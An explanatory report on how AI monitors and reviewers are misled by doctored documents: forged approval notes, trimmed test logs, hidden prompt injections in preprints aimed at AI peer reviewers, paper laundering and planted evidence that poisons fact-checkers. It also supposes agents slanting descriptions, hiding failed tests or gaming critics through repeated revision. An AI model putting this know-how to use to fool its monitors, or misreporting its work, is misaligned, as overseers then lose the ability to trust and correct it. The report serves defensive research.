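# Risks to AI-assisted oversight when monitors consult manipulable documents

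## How AI monitors judge other systems and what they read

AI oversight is the practice of checking what AI systems do and how well they do it. AI companies now give much of this checking to other AI systems, which read the work of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and editing files) and return a judgment. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. To judge a piece of work, the overseeing system often needs other documents too, such as the rules, a log of what happened or a note that somebody gave permission. Whoever or whatever wrote those documents may have had a reason to mislead.

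There is little direct evidence on how AI overseers handle doctored documents. Most of the relevant experiments and incidents come from similar settings where an AI also relies on documents to make judgments, such as reviewing scientific papers or checking claims against search results.

### Monitors and critics

A monitor is an AI system that reads what another system did and rates how suspicious or harmful it looks, whereas a critic grades the quality or correctness of the work. A code change that accidentally breaks a login page deserves a bad grade from a critic but a low suspicion score from a monitor. Well-written code that copies customer records to a stranger's server may deserve a good grade and a high suspicion score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes much the same distinction between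 watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results.

OpenAI has used the word "critic" for language models trained to write feedback on code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. In practice, the jobs of critic and safety monitor overlap. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that looks for bugs, as a critic does, but also classes it as a safety monitor because an agent could introduce a bug on purpose.

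The most obvious reason to use AI for this work is volume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company, which makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but reviewers still have to read them. The gap between volume and human capacity is even larger in monitoring for harm, where Pistillo and colleagues cite roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week at Anthropic, of which people read about 50.

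People also stop paying attention. Coding agents have traditionally asked the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. A careful engineer would probably do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own systems at stake, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

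### Review before an action and review afterwards

Some AI reviewers decide whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes one such reviewer, a feature of the company's Codex coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, its request for approval goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a safer route or stop and ask the user.

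In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) use 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI to illustrate how often agent actions need review and how often they are denied. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer makes sense because developers optimise the main agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

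Other monitors read about actions that have already happened. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. The monitor reviews transcripts and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers examine the flags and decide what to do. At OpenAI, the monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, and serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (Williams, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

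Review before an agent acts can prevent harm, but the reviewer has to decide quickly and without knowing the outcome. A reviewer who looks afterwards knows the outcome, but the damage may already be done, and anyone with access to the stored records has had time to alter them. Code review usually falls in between, since the agent has finished the work but the company hasn't yet put it into use.

### One review, step by step

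In a hypothetical case of code review, a company asks an agent to make its nightly backups faster. The agent edits the backup program, runs the tests and proposes a change to the company's main code.

The monitor reads the change first. Most of it is harmless tidying, but one line switches off the step that compares each backup with the original files. A saboteur who wanted the backups to fail unnoticed might write this line. The monitor then checks the test log, which shows that every test passed. In the specification, the document that sets out what the program must do, it finds a paragraph that permits weekly comparison instead of nightly. Finally, it reads the ticket, an entry in the system where staff request and approve work. The ticket contains a note from the storage team approving the removal, with a weekly job to replace the step. The monitor lowers its suspicion score, and the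 change goes through.

That score fell because of the log, the specification and the ticket, not because of anything in the code. The monitor never verified who wrote those documents.

Monitors benefit from reading more than the change under review, although limiting them to the change might seem safer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a code reviewer that could read the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the change.

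Developers disagree about how much to show an AI reviewer. The reviewer in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because hostile text tends to enter there. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. OpenAI's Auto-review includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool output, but not its hidden reasoning.

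Anthropic has since restored some of its reviewer's context, mainly facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. After that hardening, the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Reading almost nothing has drawbacks too, so the useful question seems to be which documents a monitor should trust, and for what.

### The documents and who can write to them

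A fuller review of the backup change might add the agent's track record and a page from the backup software's online manual, bringing the total to five kinds of document. The monitor would find the manual page by retrieval, which means searching a collection and placing the passages found in the model's input.

| Kind | What it contains | In the backup case | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
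| Submission | The work handed over for judgment | The code change | The monitored agent; also an outsider whose code the agent copied |
| Record | What happened | The test log and the approval ticket | For logs, the logging software, the programs whose output it stores, and administrators; for tickets, any person or agent with an account |
| Rules document | What is allowed | The specification | The people responsible for the rules, and anyone else with editing rights |
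| Background file | Facts about the system being judged | The agent's track record | The developer's staff; the agent too, if the file is its stored memory |
| Retrieved outside source | Passages from a website or other collection | The manual page | The publisher; on an open website, almost anyone |

More people can often edit a rules document than its title suggests. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the AI reviewer searches the repository for files named AGENTS.md and follows the review guidelines in them, giving priority to the file closest to each piece of changed code. This lets each team set its own standards, but it also puts the rules for the review in the same repository as the code under review. Unless the company protects those files separately, anyone who can change the code can propose a change to the rules.

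Logs have a similar weakness. Logging software may accurately record the output of a program that the agent wrote, but the record is little evidence that the output is true. Current systems store agents' memories as text. Taylor, a researcher on the AI Security Institute's report, considers this a help to oversight because overseers can read the memories, but text is also easy to edit.

### Who might mislead a monitor, and how

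The monitored agent, the system whose work the monitor is judging, is an obvious possible source of manipulated documents because it writes the submission and much of the record. It could manipulate them without having secret aims. Anthropic distinguishes a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal, from an overeager one, which is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. An overeager agent might well describe its work in whatever terms get the work accepted.

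An outsider has no legitimate access and has to reach the monitor through material that the monitor or the agent takes in, such as a web page, a software package or an email. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, for example by editing a specification or approving a ticket under false pretences. Pistillo and colleagues also describe AI agents as occupying an "insider" position, because companies give them permissions like those of employees. The comparison is fair, but keeping the word for people makes it easier to distinguish what the agent could have written from what an employee could have written. One party can also act through another, as when an outsider uses a web page to take control of an agent, which then writes a misleading ticket.

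Collusion is a different problem. There the monitor knowingly shields the system it is meant to judge, and accurate documents won't help.

A document can mislead a monitor through prompt injection, which is text in the document that the model treats as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a CV with hidden text telling an AI recruitment system to approve the candidate. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, language models have no inherent division between data and instructions, and current defences try to add one on top.

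The other ways of misleading a judge need no instruction. The backup ticket could falsely state that the storage team gave its approval. Someone could delete the one failed test from the log and leave only true lines. Or the agent could slant the presentation by writing three pages on the tidying and half a sentence on the comparison step. Planted evidence is a false or misleading document that contains no instruction and that someone places where a judge will find it. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Checking each statement against the facts would expose the false approval but not the missing test. Finding the missing test would take a second copy of the log or a list of the expected tests.

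Documents can also contain errors by accident. A storage engineer might approve the wrong ticket, or a specification might describe last year's backup system. AI judges make mistakes too. McAleese and colleagues found that their AI critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Since either kind of error can produce a wrong verdict, a wrong verdict is poor evidence that someone manipulated a document.

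An honest error may match a lie word for word, but the two differ in where they appear. A manipulator puts a false statement where there is something to hide. There is no particular reason to expect honest errors and outdated text more often around sabotaged changes than around legitimate ones, and they can make good work look bad as easily as they make bad work look good.

### What an approval note is worth

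Approvals strongly influence AI reviewers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but inferred too much from a real sign of the user's consent. A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when the sign of consent may itself be false.

Suppose that 1% of proposed changes are sabotage. An approval note accompanies 60% of legitimate changes and only 1% of sabotaged ones, because the people who approve changes are hard to fool. Out of 100,000 changes, 1,000 are sabotage and 99,000 are legitimate. Notes accompany 10 of the sabotaged changes and 59,400 of the legitimate ones. For a change with a note, then, the probability of sabotage is

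10 / (10 + 59,400) ≈ 0.017%.

The note has cut the probability from 1% to about a sixtieth of that, and a monitor would be right to relax.

Now suppose that the saboteur can write the note, and does so just often enough to match honest practice. Notes now accompany 60% of the sabotaged changes as well, which is 600 of them, and the probability becomes

600 / (600 + 59,400) = 1%.

The probability of sabotage is now back where it started, so the note is worth nothing as evidence, even though its wording may not have changed. A monitor that still assumes only honest approvers can write notes will put the probability at 0.017%, about one-sixtieth of the true figure. If the company approves every change that has a note, it will expect to miss 10 sabotaged changes but will miss 600.

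The same monitor will also be unfair to people who don't write notes, because it will overestimate the probability that their changes are sabotage. Under its old assumption, that probability is 2.4% (990 sabotaged changes against 39,600 legitimate ones), but the true figure is now 1%.

The monitor's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it is wrong about who could have written the note, and reading the note more carefully won't fix that. Something outside the text has to make the note hard for a saboteur to produce, such as a digital signature that only the approver can create. This protection also has to be very reliable. If one saboteur in ten can write the note at will, and the rest obtain one 1% of the time, notes accompany 69 sabotaged changes instead of 10. The probability of sabotage is then about 0.12%, seven times the monitor's estimate.

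## Scientific papers written to sway AI reviewers

Peer reviewers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and they rely almost entirely on what its authors provide. Many reviewers now have a language model do some or all of the reading and critique the paper's quality. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Authors know that a model may well read their work, and some have written their papers to sway it.

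### Hidden instructions in preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science. The authors had used white text or tiny fonts, so a person would see nothing odd, but a model would still read the instructions. Some demanded a positive review, and one told the model to praise the paper's "exceptional novelty".

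Within a week, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, had counted 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to admit. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites and none in published papers. Lin searched for known phrases, so the search would have missed instructions worded differently.

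Researchers whose papers contained hidden text meant to sway AI reviewers disagreed about whether this was wrong. A KAIST professor called the practice inappropriate and said their paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban AI reviewing, so on this view the hidden text only affects reviewers who are already breaking the rules.

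Lin counters that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a different paper. All 18 papers had instructions that favoured their authors. An author whose "trap" worked would receive a glowing review, and so would have little reason to report the reviewer's use of AI.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* states that a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though the conference barred its 2025 reviewers from using AI to write reviews. It compares the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. This seems right, not least because the practice would hurt other authors competing for places at the conference. ICML explicitly allows hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

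In 2025, ICML found prompt injection in a handful of papers it had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, it judged rejection too severe, so it contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, and ICML lists it among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", in which an author's other papers can be rejected along with the offending one.

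### How well the instructions work

Whether such text changes a review depends heavily on the model. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open*, reports the most alarming figures. The study used four versions of one urology manuscript, one sound and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the manuscripts with and without a hidden sentence recommending acceptance, 30 times in each condition.

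When Choi and colleagues used a neutral prompt to request reviews, the hidden sentence raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. Gemini's average score rose from 2.5 to the maximum of 5. When the prompt asked for strict reviews, Claude and Gemini still accepted every manuscript that contained the hidden sentence. GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions, but its scores also rose. The hidden sentence also weakened the criticism in the reviews, reducing the share that caught all the deliberate flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%.

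The models were small and already old when the study appeared, and they all read versions of a single paper. The thirty repetitions show how reliably the trick works on that paper, but not how many others it would work on.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 on 180 medical manuscripts. They first asked each model whether to accept or reject a manuscript, then hid an instruction in the manuscript to recommend the opposite. The models changed their recommendation in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). In a third round, the researchers told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it. The models still departed from their original recommendation in 553 cases (76.8%).

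Those totals mostly describe attempts to turn an acceptance into a rejection, which no author would want, because the models had at first accepted 643 of the 720 manuscripts. In the 77 cases where a model had first recommended rejection, the hidden text turned the verdict into an acceptance 58 times (75%) without the warning and 31 times (40%) with it. So the warning, which looks almost useless in the totals, helped a good deal more against self-serving authors. However, 77 cases is a small sample, and the study did not repeat the reviews without hidden text. Since the models accepted about nine manuscripts in ten anyway, some of those rejections might have become acceptances on a second reading.

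Models sometimes followed hidden instructions even when they had noticed them. After the warning, DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. Claude reported it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation in 38.9%. A person who reads DeepSeek's full answer could see the report and discard the recommendation, but an automated system that collects only recommendations would miss the report.

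Some newer models do much better. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added the same hidden demand for a positive review to 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences and tested 12 models on them. They then looked at papers the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for five of the models.

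| Model | Version date | Papers whose score rose | Papers whose score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |

Part of the gap in the last column arises because GPT-5.4 gave nearly every paper less than 8 to begin with, so papers often had further to rise. But the column for any rise at all shows the same split. The newest model in the table is among the most easily swayed, which suggests that the developer's choices matter more than how recent the model is. GPT-5.4's resistance is encouraging, but Li and colleagues tested only one instruction in their main comparison. Its wording had been in the press since 2025, and a model could resist it and still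 follow other instructions.

### ICML's trap for reviewers

Earlier in 2026, ICML's organisers had seen models follow a very different instruction. The conference's reviewers worked under one of two policies that year. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to write reviews or suggest criticisms. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

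Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers checked compliance by adapting a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever write both by accident. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of any false accusation across the whole exercise at 0.0001.

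The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers themselves. Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026) explains that at least one author of each paper has to review. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to those 398 people, about 2% of all submissions. Some of them must have been reviewing on behalf of more than one paper. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML rejected no papers because of them. The post originally described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, but ICML corrected this on 26 March.

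ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, where the organisers took no action, so the rate among Policy A reviewers must be higher. That rate is also a minimum, because the method would have missed reviewers who rewrote the model's text or found the instruction. News of the method was public for almost the entire review period.

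The finding most relevant to AI oversight is that the reviewers' tools followed instructions in the document under review. This happened in ordinary use, and the users either didn't notice or didn't care. We can't tell from the cases caught how often this happens, because a tool that ignored the instruction left no trace. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, however, most frontier models complied more than 80% of the time.

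That is hard to reconcile with the resistance of models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Li and colleagues' experiment, unless models object to some instructions more than others. They may resist a demand for praise because it looks like an attack, yet follow a request to use a certain phrase because it looks harmless. If this explanation is right, the newer models have learned to distrust suspicious requests in documents without learning to treat documents only as evidence, and an attacker could still manipulate them with a request that looks harmless.

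NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used the same kind of trap in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who thinks a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that researchers had overwhelmingly supported ICML's version because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

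Auer converts some papers to Word documents, which made the hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text, but he withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He could not determine from the text alone who had written it. A monitor that treats every hidden instruction as an attack by the submitter would make the same mistake.

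### Paper laundering

Hidden instructions are easy to define and forbid, but Baumann and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need them, which they call paper laundering. An author gives a language model the paper's source file and an AI-written review, has it rewrite the paper without running new experiments, and submits the result.

Baumann and colleagues had two models rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026, using four versions of the rewriting request, and had three models review the results. Across the 24 combinations of request, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

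That average reflects more than presentation. One of the four requests told the rewriter to jailbreak the reviewer, meaning to get around its safeguards. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support, which is closer to making things up than to polishing.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, separated presentation from content more strictly. Their system could rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion, and rephrase the methods description without changing the facts, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. For up to eight rounds, it collected new AI reviews after each rewrite, used them to plan the next attempt, and kept the best version so far.

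Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers on more than 500 recent preprints. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Much of the gain came from repeated feedback. On a smaller set of papers with the two Claude reviewers, a single rewrite raised scores by 0.25 to 0.33 points, while the full method raised them by 1.02 to 1.53.

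One paper in the study tested its idea on only two datasets. Its score rose from 3 (reject) to 6 (weak accept), although the datasets and results stayed the same. The first review listed six weaknesses. The later review dropped three and softened the other three, although the authors had fixed none of them. The reviewer apparently mistook discussing a problem for solving it.

The rewriting made the reviewers' praise stronger in 86.1% of rounds, but it also made their criticism harsher in 31.6%. Scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments. The AI reviewers could still detect missing experiments, even if they penalized them too little.

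Removing hidden text does nothing against any of this. A filter for hidden text deletes words that software can read but a person can't see, and a laundered paper has none. A filter for instructions also fails, because the paper contains only claims about what the research achieved. Each sentence may even be defensible by itself. The problem is that the reviewer gives these claims too much weight, and deleting text from the paper can't fix that.

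There is also no obvious rule to enforce. ICML lets authors use language models to help with writing, and Baumann and colleagues say that laundering doesn't necessarily break any current conference policy. Authors remain responsible for every claim, so an invented interpretation could get them into trouble, but a flattering summary of real results would not.

Some of the higher score that a paper gets from laundering may be deserved, since human reviewers also mark papers down for being unclear. Li and colleagues found that people complain about clarity more than most AI reviewers do. But Yang and colleagues found that edits that only polished the prose or tidied tables had less effect than edits that changed how a paper presented its significance. Clearer writing should also make a missing experiment easier to spot, and it shouldn't lead a reviewer to count the use of two datasets as a strength.

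Another objection is that human reviewers are unreliable too. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues reply that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas models tend to make the same ones. In their simulations, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. A rewrite that raises one model's score will therefore often raise another's, so a panel of three AI reviewers gives less protection than three independent reviewers would.

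Both papers favour testing the AI reviewer before relying on it. Organisers can give it two versions of a paper that present the same evidence differently, and check whether the scores differ. This won't improve a weak reviewer, but it would show how much presentation alone can raise a score.

### From authors to agents

An AI agent that submits a code change is like a paper's author in that it describes its own work. But a company has some defences that a conference lacks. It can hide the description from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with its agents' prose when deciding on permissions, whereas hiding a paper's prose would leave mostly tables to review. A company can also run the code against tests that the agent didn't write, and the description can't change the results.

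The models in all of these experiments judged the quality of submissions and never had to say whether one looked like sabotage, so the results are better evidence about critics than about monitors. They can't show whether a monitor that expects deception would discount a flattering account or be reassured by it.

The biggest difference is that an agent can often revise its work and try again within minutes, while a conference author submits once and waits months for a decision. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that repeated attempts matter even without bad intent. They ran an agent that revised papers over several rounds without trying to game the reviewer, and it gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than half of what the deliberate method gained on the same papers. An overeager coding agent that keeps revising until its critic is satisfied could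 also end up gaming the critic without meaning to.

Repeated attempts also let luck in. Suppose that a critic's score for the same piece of work varies randomly from one reading to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An agent makes eight versions, all equally good, and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of eight such draws lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent can expect to gain

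1.42 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43 points

without improving anything. That is nearly as much as Baumann and colleagues' launderers gained. Some of the gain in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have the same origin, although they averaged several reviews of each version to reduce the noise. A company can remove this luck by having the critic score the final version afresh and ignoring the earlier scores. It would still have to deal with whatever the agent had learned about the critic's tastes.

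Authors can ask a commercial model to review a draft as often as they like between conference deadlines. This can help even if the conference uses a different model, since Yang and colleagues found that rewrites tuned to one model also worked on another. A company could be better protected than a conference, because it can keep its AI critic private and count how often each agent consults it.

Punishment is harder to transfer from peer review to AI oversight. The papers with hidden instructions carried names and universities, and an author caught by ICML risks losing publications and a reputation. A company will usually know which agent wrote a change, and can reject the change or withdraw the agent's permissions, but the agent has no career to lose. An outsider who hides text in a software package for an AI scanner to read may be anonymous and out of reach.

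Hidden instructions would also be harder to find in a company's internal code changes and tickets. Nikkei and Lin found the ones in preprints because preprints are public and searchable. Outsiders can't search a company's internal records, so the company would have to look for the instructions itself.

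## Fact-checkers that retrieve planted evidence

Many AI judges have to look things up, and automated fact-checkers are the best-studied example. They search for evidence on a claim and then decide whether it is true, so someone who wants a false claim to pass can plant supporting evidence for them to find. A monitor that searches a company's tickets and manuals works similarly, but the experiments concern public claims and general-knowledge questions, not code changes.

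### From claim to verdict

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A simple fact-checker would search for the claim as written. Newer ones are agents that break the claim into smaller questions, such as who first published the letter, and write a search query for each.

The search software turns the query and every document in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's and passes the top few, often five, to a language model, which uses them to answer the question. After answering all the questions, the model combines the answers into a verdict, typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", and writes a justification. The Connery letter came from Scoopertino, a satirical website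 about Apple, so the right verdict is "refuted".

Someone plants a document before the search starts, by adding it to the collection or posting it on a website that the checker searches. To work, the document must rank among the few passages that the model will read, and the model must rely on it over whatever else the search finds. Some experiments test only the second condition. *Debate to Deceive* (2026), for instance, puts misleading passages directly into a fact-checker's evidence.

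### Hiding evidence and planting it

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) described the problem before fact-checkers ran on today's large language models. It distinguishes hiding the evidence a checker needs from planting evidence that misleads it. People had already done both by hand on Wikipedia, deleting political scandals and changing the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

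Abdelnabi and Fritz automated both methods and tested them on FEVER, a collection of 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the largest drops in accuracy they measured for their main fact-checker.

| | Hiding | Planting |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needed | Permission to replace existing text | Permission to add text |
| Usual wrong verdict | "Not enough information" | "Supported" |
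| Accuracy before and after | True claims: 89.0% to 25.9% | False claims: 71.2% to 38.4% |

Planted evidence misled the fact-checker even though the true evidence was still there. Adding a single sentence lowered the checker's accuracy on false claims to 44%. But planting evidence had little success in making it reject true claims.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested one way of hiding evidence without adding false statements. They had a model paraphrase the relevant sentences and kept the versions that left out the important detail. Fact-checking accuracy on true claims fell to 51.0%. Checking the article's remaining sentences would not reveal the omission, just as checking the remaining entries in a log would not reveal that a failed test was missing.

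The effect of hiding evidence depends on what a monitor does when it finds none. If the monitor approves a change unless it finds a rule against it, a saboteur can get a forbidden change approved by hiding the rule. If the monitor instead requires evidence that the change is permitted, hiding the rule doesn't help, and the saboteur has to plant false evidence of permission. The second policy is safer, but it also delays honest work when permission is poorly documented.

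*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) tests agents that search the web. It counts cases where a fake document leaves the agent unable to answer as a separate kind of harm. It also counts a correct answer as a successful attack if the agent relied mainly on the fake document. This is a sensible standard for oversight, because a monitor that reaches the right verdict by relying on a forged page will reach the wrong one when the forger changes the page.

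The checkers in *Fact-Saboteurs* used small language models that are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Research on defences has not caught up with the attacks, though. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, surveyed 53 attacks and found fact-checking defences against only 13. Thirteen of the 53 attacks tamper only with evidence, and the defences covered two of those. These counts don't measure how much damage the attacks do, and one good defence could matter more than ten narrow ones.

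Of the 53 attacks in the survey, 38 change the claim instead of the evidence. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewording claims, without planting anything, can reduce the accuracy of fact-checkers that search for evidence from 78.7% to 53.7%. An agent that describes its own code change is in a similar position, because if the monitor searches only for what the description mentions, the agent effectively chooses the search terms.

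### Fact-checking agents

He et al. tested whether planted evidence could mislead two fact-checking agents, DEFAME and InFact, both running on GPT-4o mini. They used real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim came with its own collection of web documents, 823 on average. For each agent, they kept only the claims it had judged correctly, about 270, and then added planted texts of up to 30 words to the collections.

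When the planted texts made up 1% of the collection, or about eight short texts per claim, 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's flipped between true and false. At 8%, 63.6% and 59.9% flipped. Some verdicts might have flipped on a second run without any attack, but chance can't explain most of the effect, because the crudest planted text, which merely asserted the desired answer, flipped only 17.8% and 14.6%.

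Planted instructions did hardly better than that, at 19.3% and 16.1%. A sentence that tells a model what verdict to give doesn't look much like evidence about Sean Connery, so the search often doesn't retrieve it. In peer review, by contrast, the model reads the whole paper, so a hidden instruction doesn't have to be retrieved before it can influence the model.

Breaking a claim into smaller questions gave the two agents some protection. At the 8% level, an older attack whose planted texts targeted the whole claim flipped 57.4% of a simple checker's verdicts, but 42.4% and 45.3% of the agents'. The attack by He and colleagues targeted the smaller questions the agents were likely to ask, which removed most of their advantage. It flipped 65.7% of the simple checker's verdicts and only slightly fewer of the agents'.

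The attack also used the justifications that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts. At the 1% level, the share of flipped verdicts rose from 33.6% to 46.0% when the attacker knew which parts of a claim InFact had relied on most. At 8%, the gain was only three percentage points, because the attacker had enough planted texts to cover every part of the claim. AI oversight involves a similar trade-off, since the reasons OpenAI's Auto-review gives for its denials help an honest agent but would also reveal to a dishonest one what evidence was missing.

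Naming sources carries a similar risk because it can show attackers where to plant false documents. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified websites that commercial AI search tools cited, then published a profile of an invented person on two of them, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved passages.) ChatGPT and Perplexity both used the profile in their answers. This was an easy test because no true pages about the person existed to contradict the false ones. It shows that outsiders can get a planted document retrieved and used, but not that the tools would favor it over accurate documents.

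The same researchers' laboratory tests did include true documents. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% to between 37% and 52%, depending on the search software. However, on average about four or more of the five retrieved documents were planted, so the model usually had little true evidence to read.

### Outnumbering the planted documents

If planted documents succeed partly by crowding out true ones, a collection with more true documents should be safer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this. "Poisoning" means adding planted documents to a collection. Seven of the paper's 13 attacks tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer, and they succeeded between 51% and 97% of the time on a standard set of general-knowledge questions.

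Zhang and colleagues then added more texts containing the correct answers. The success rates fell to 4–50% with a moderate number of added texts and to 0–20% with a large number. In the original collection, most searches had found only one correct passage, which left four of the five places open. Retrieving more passages from that collection didn't help, because most of the extra ones were irrelevant.

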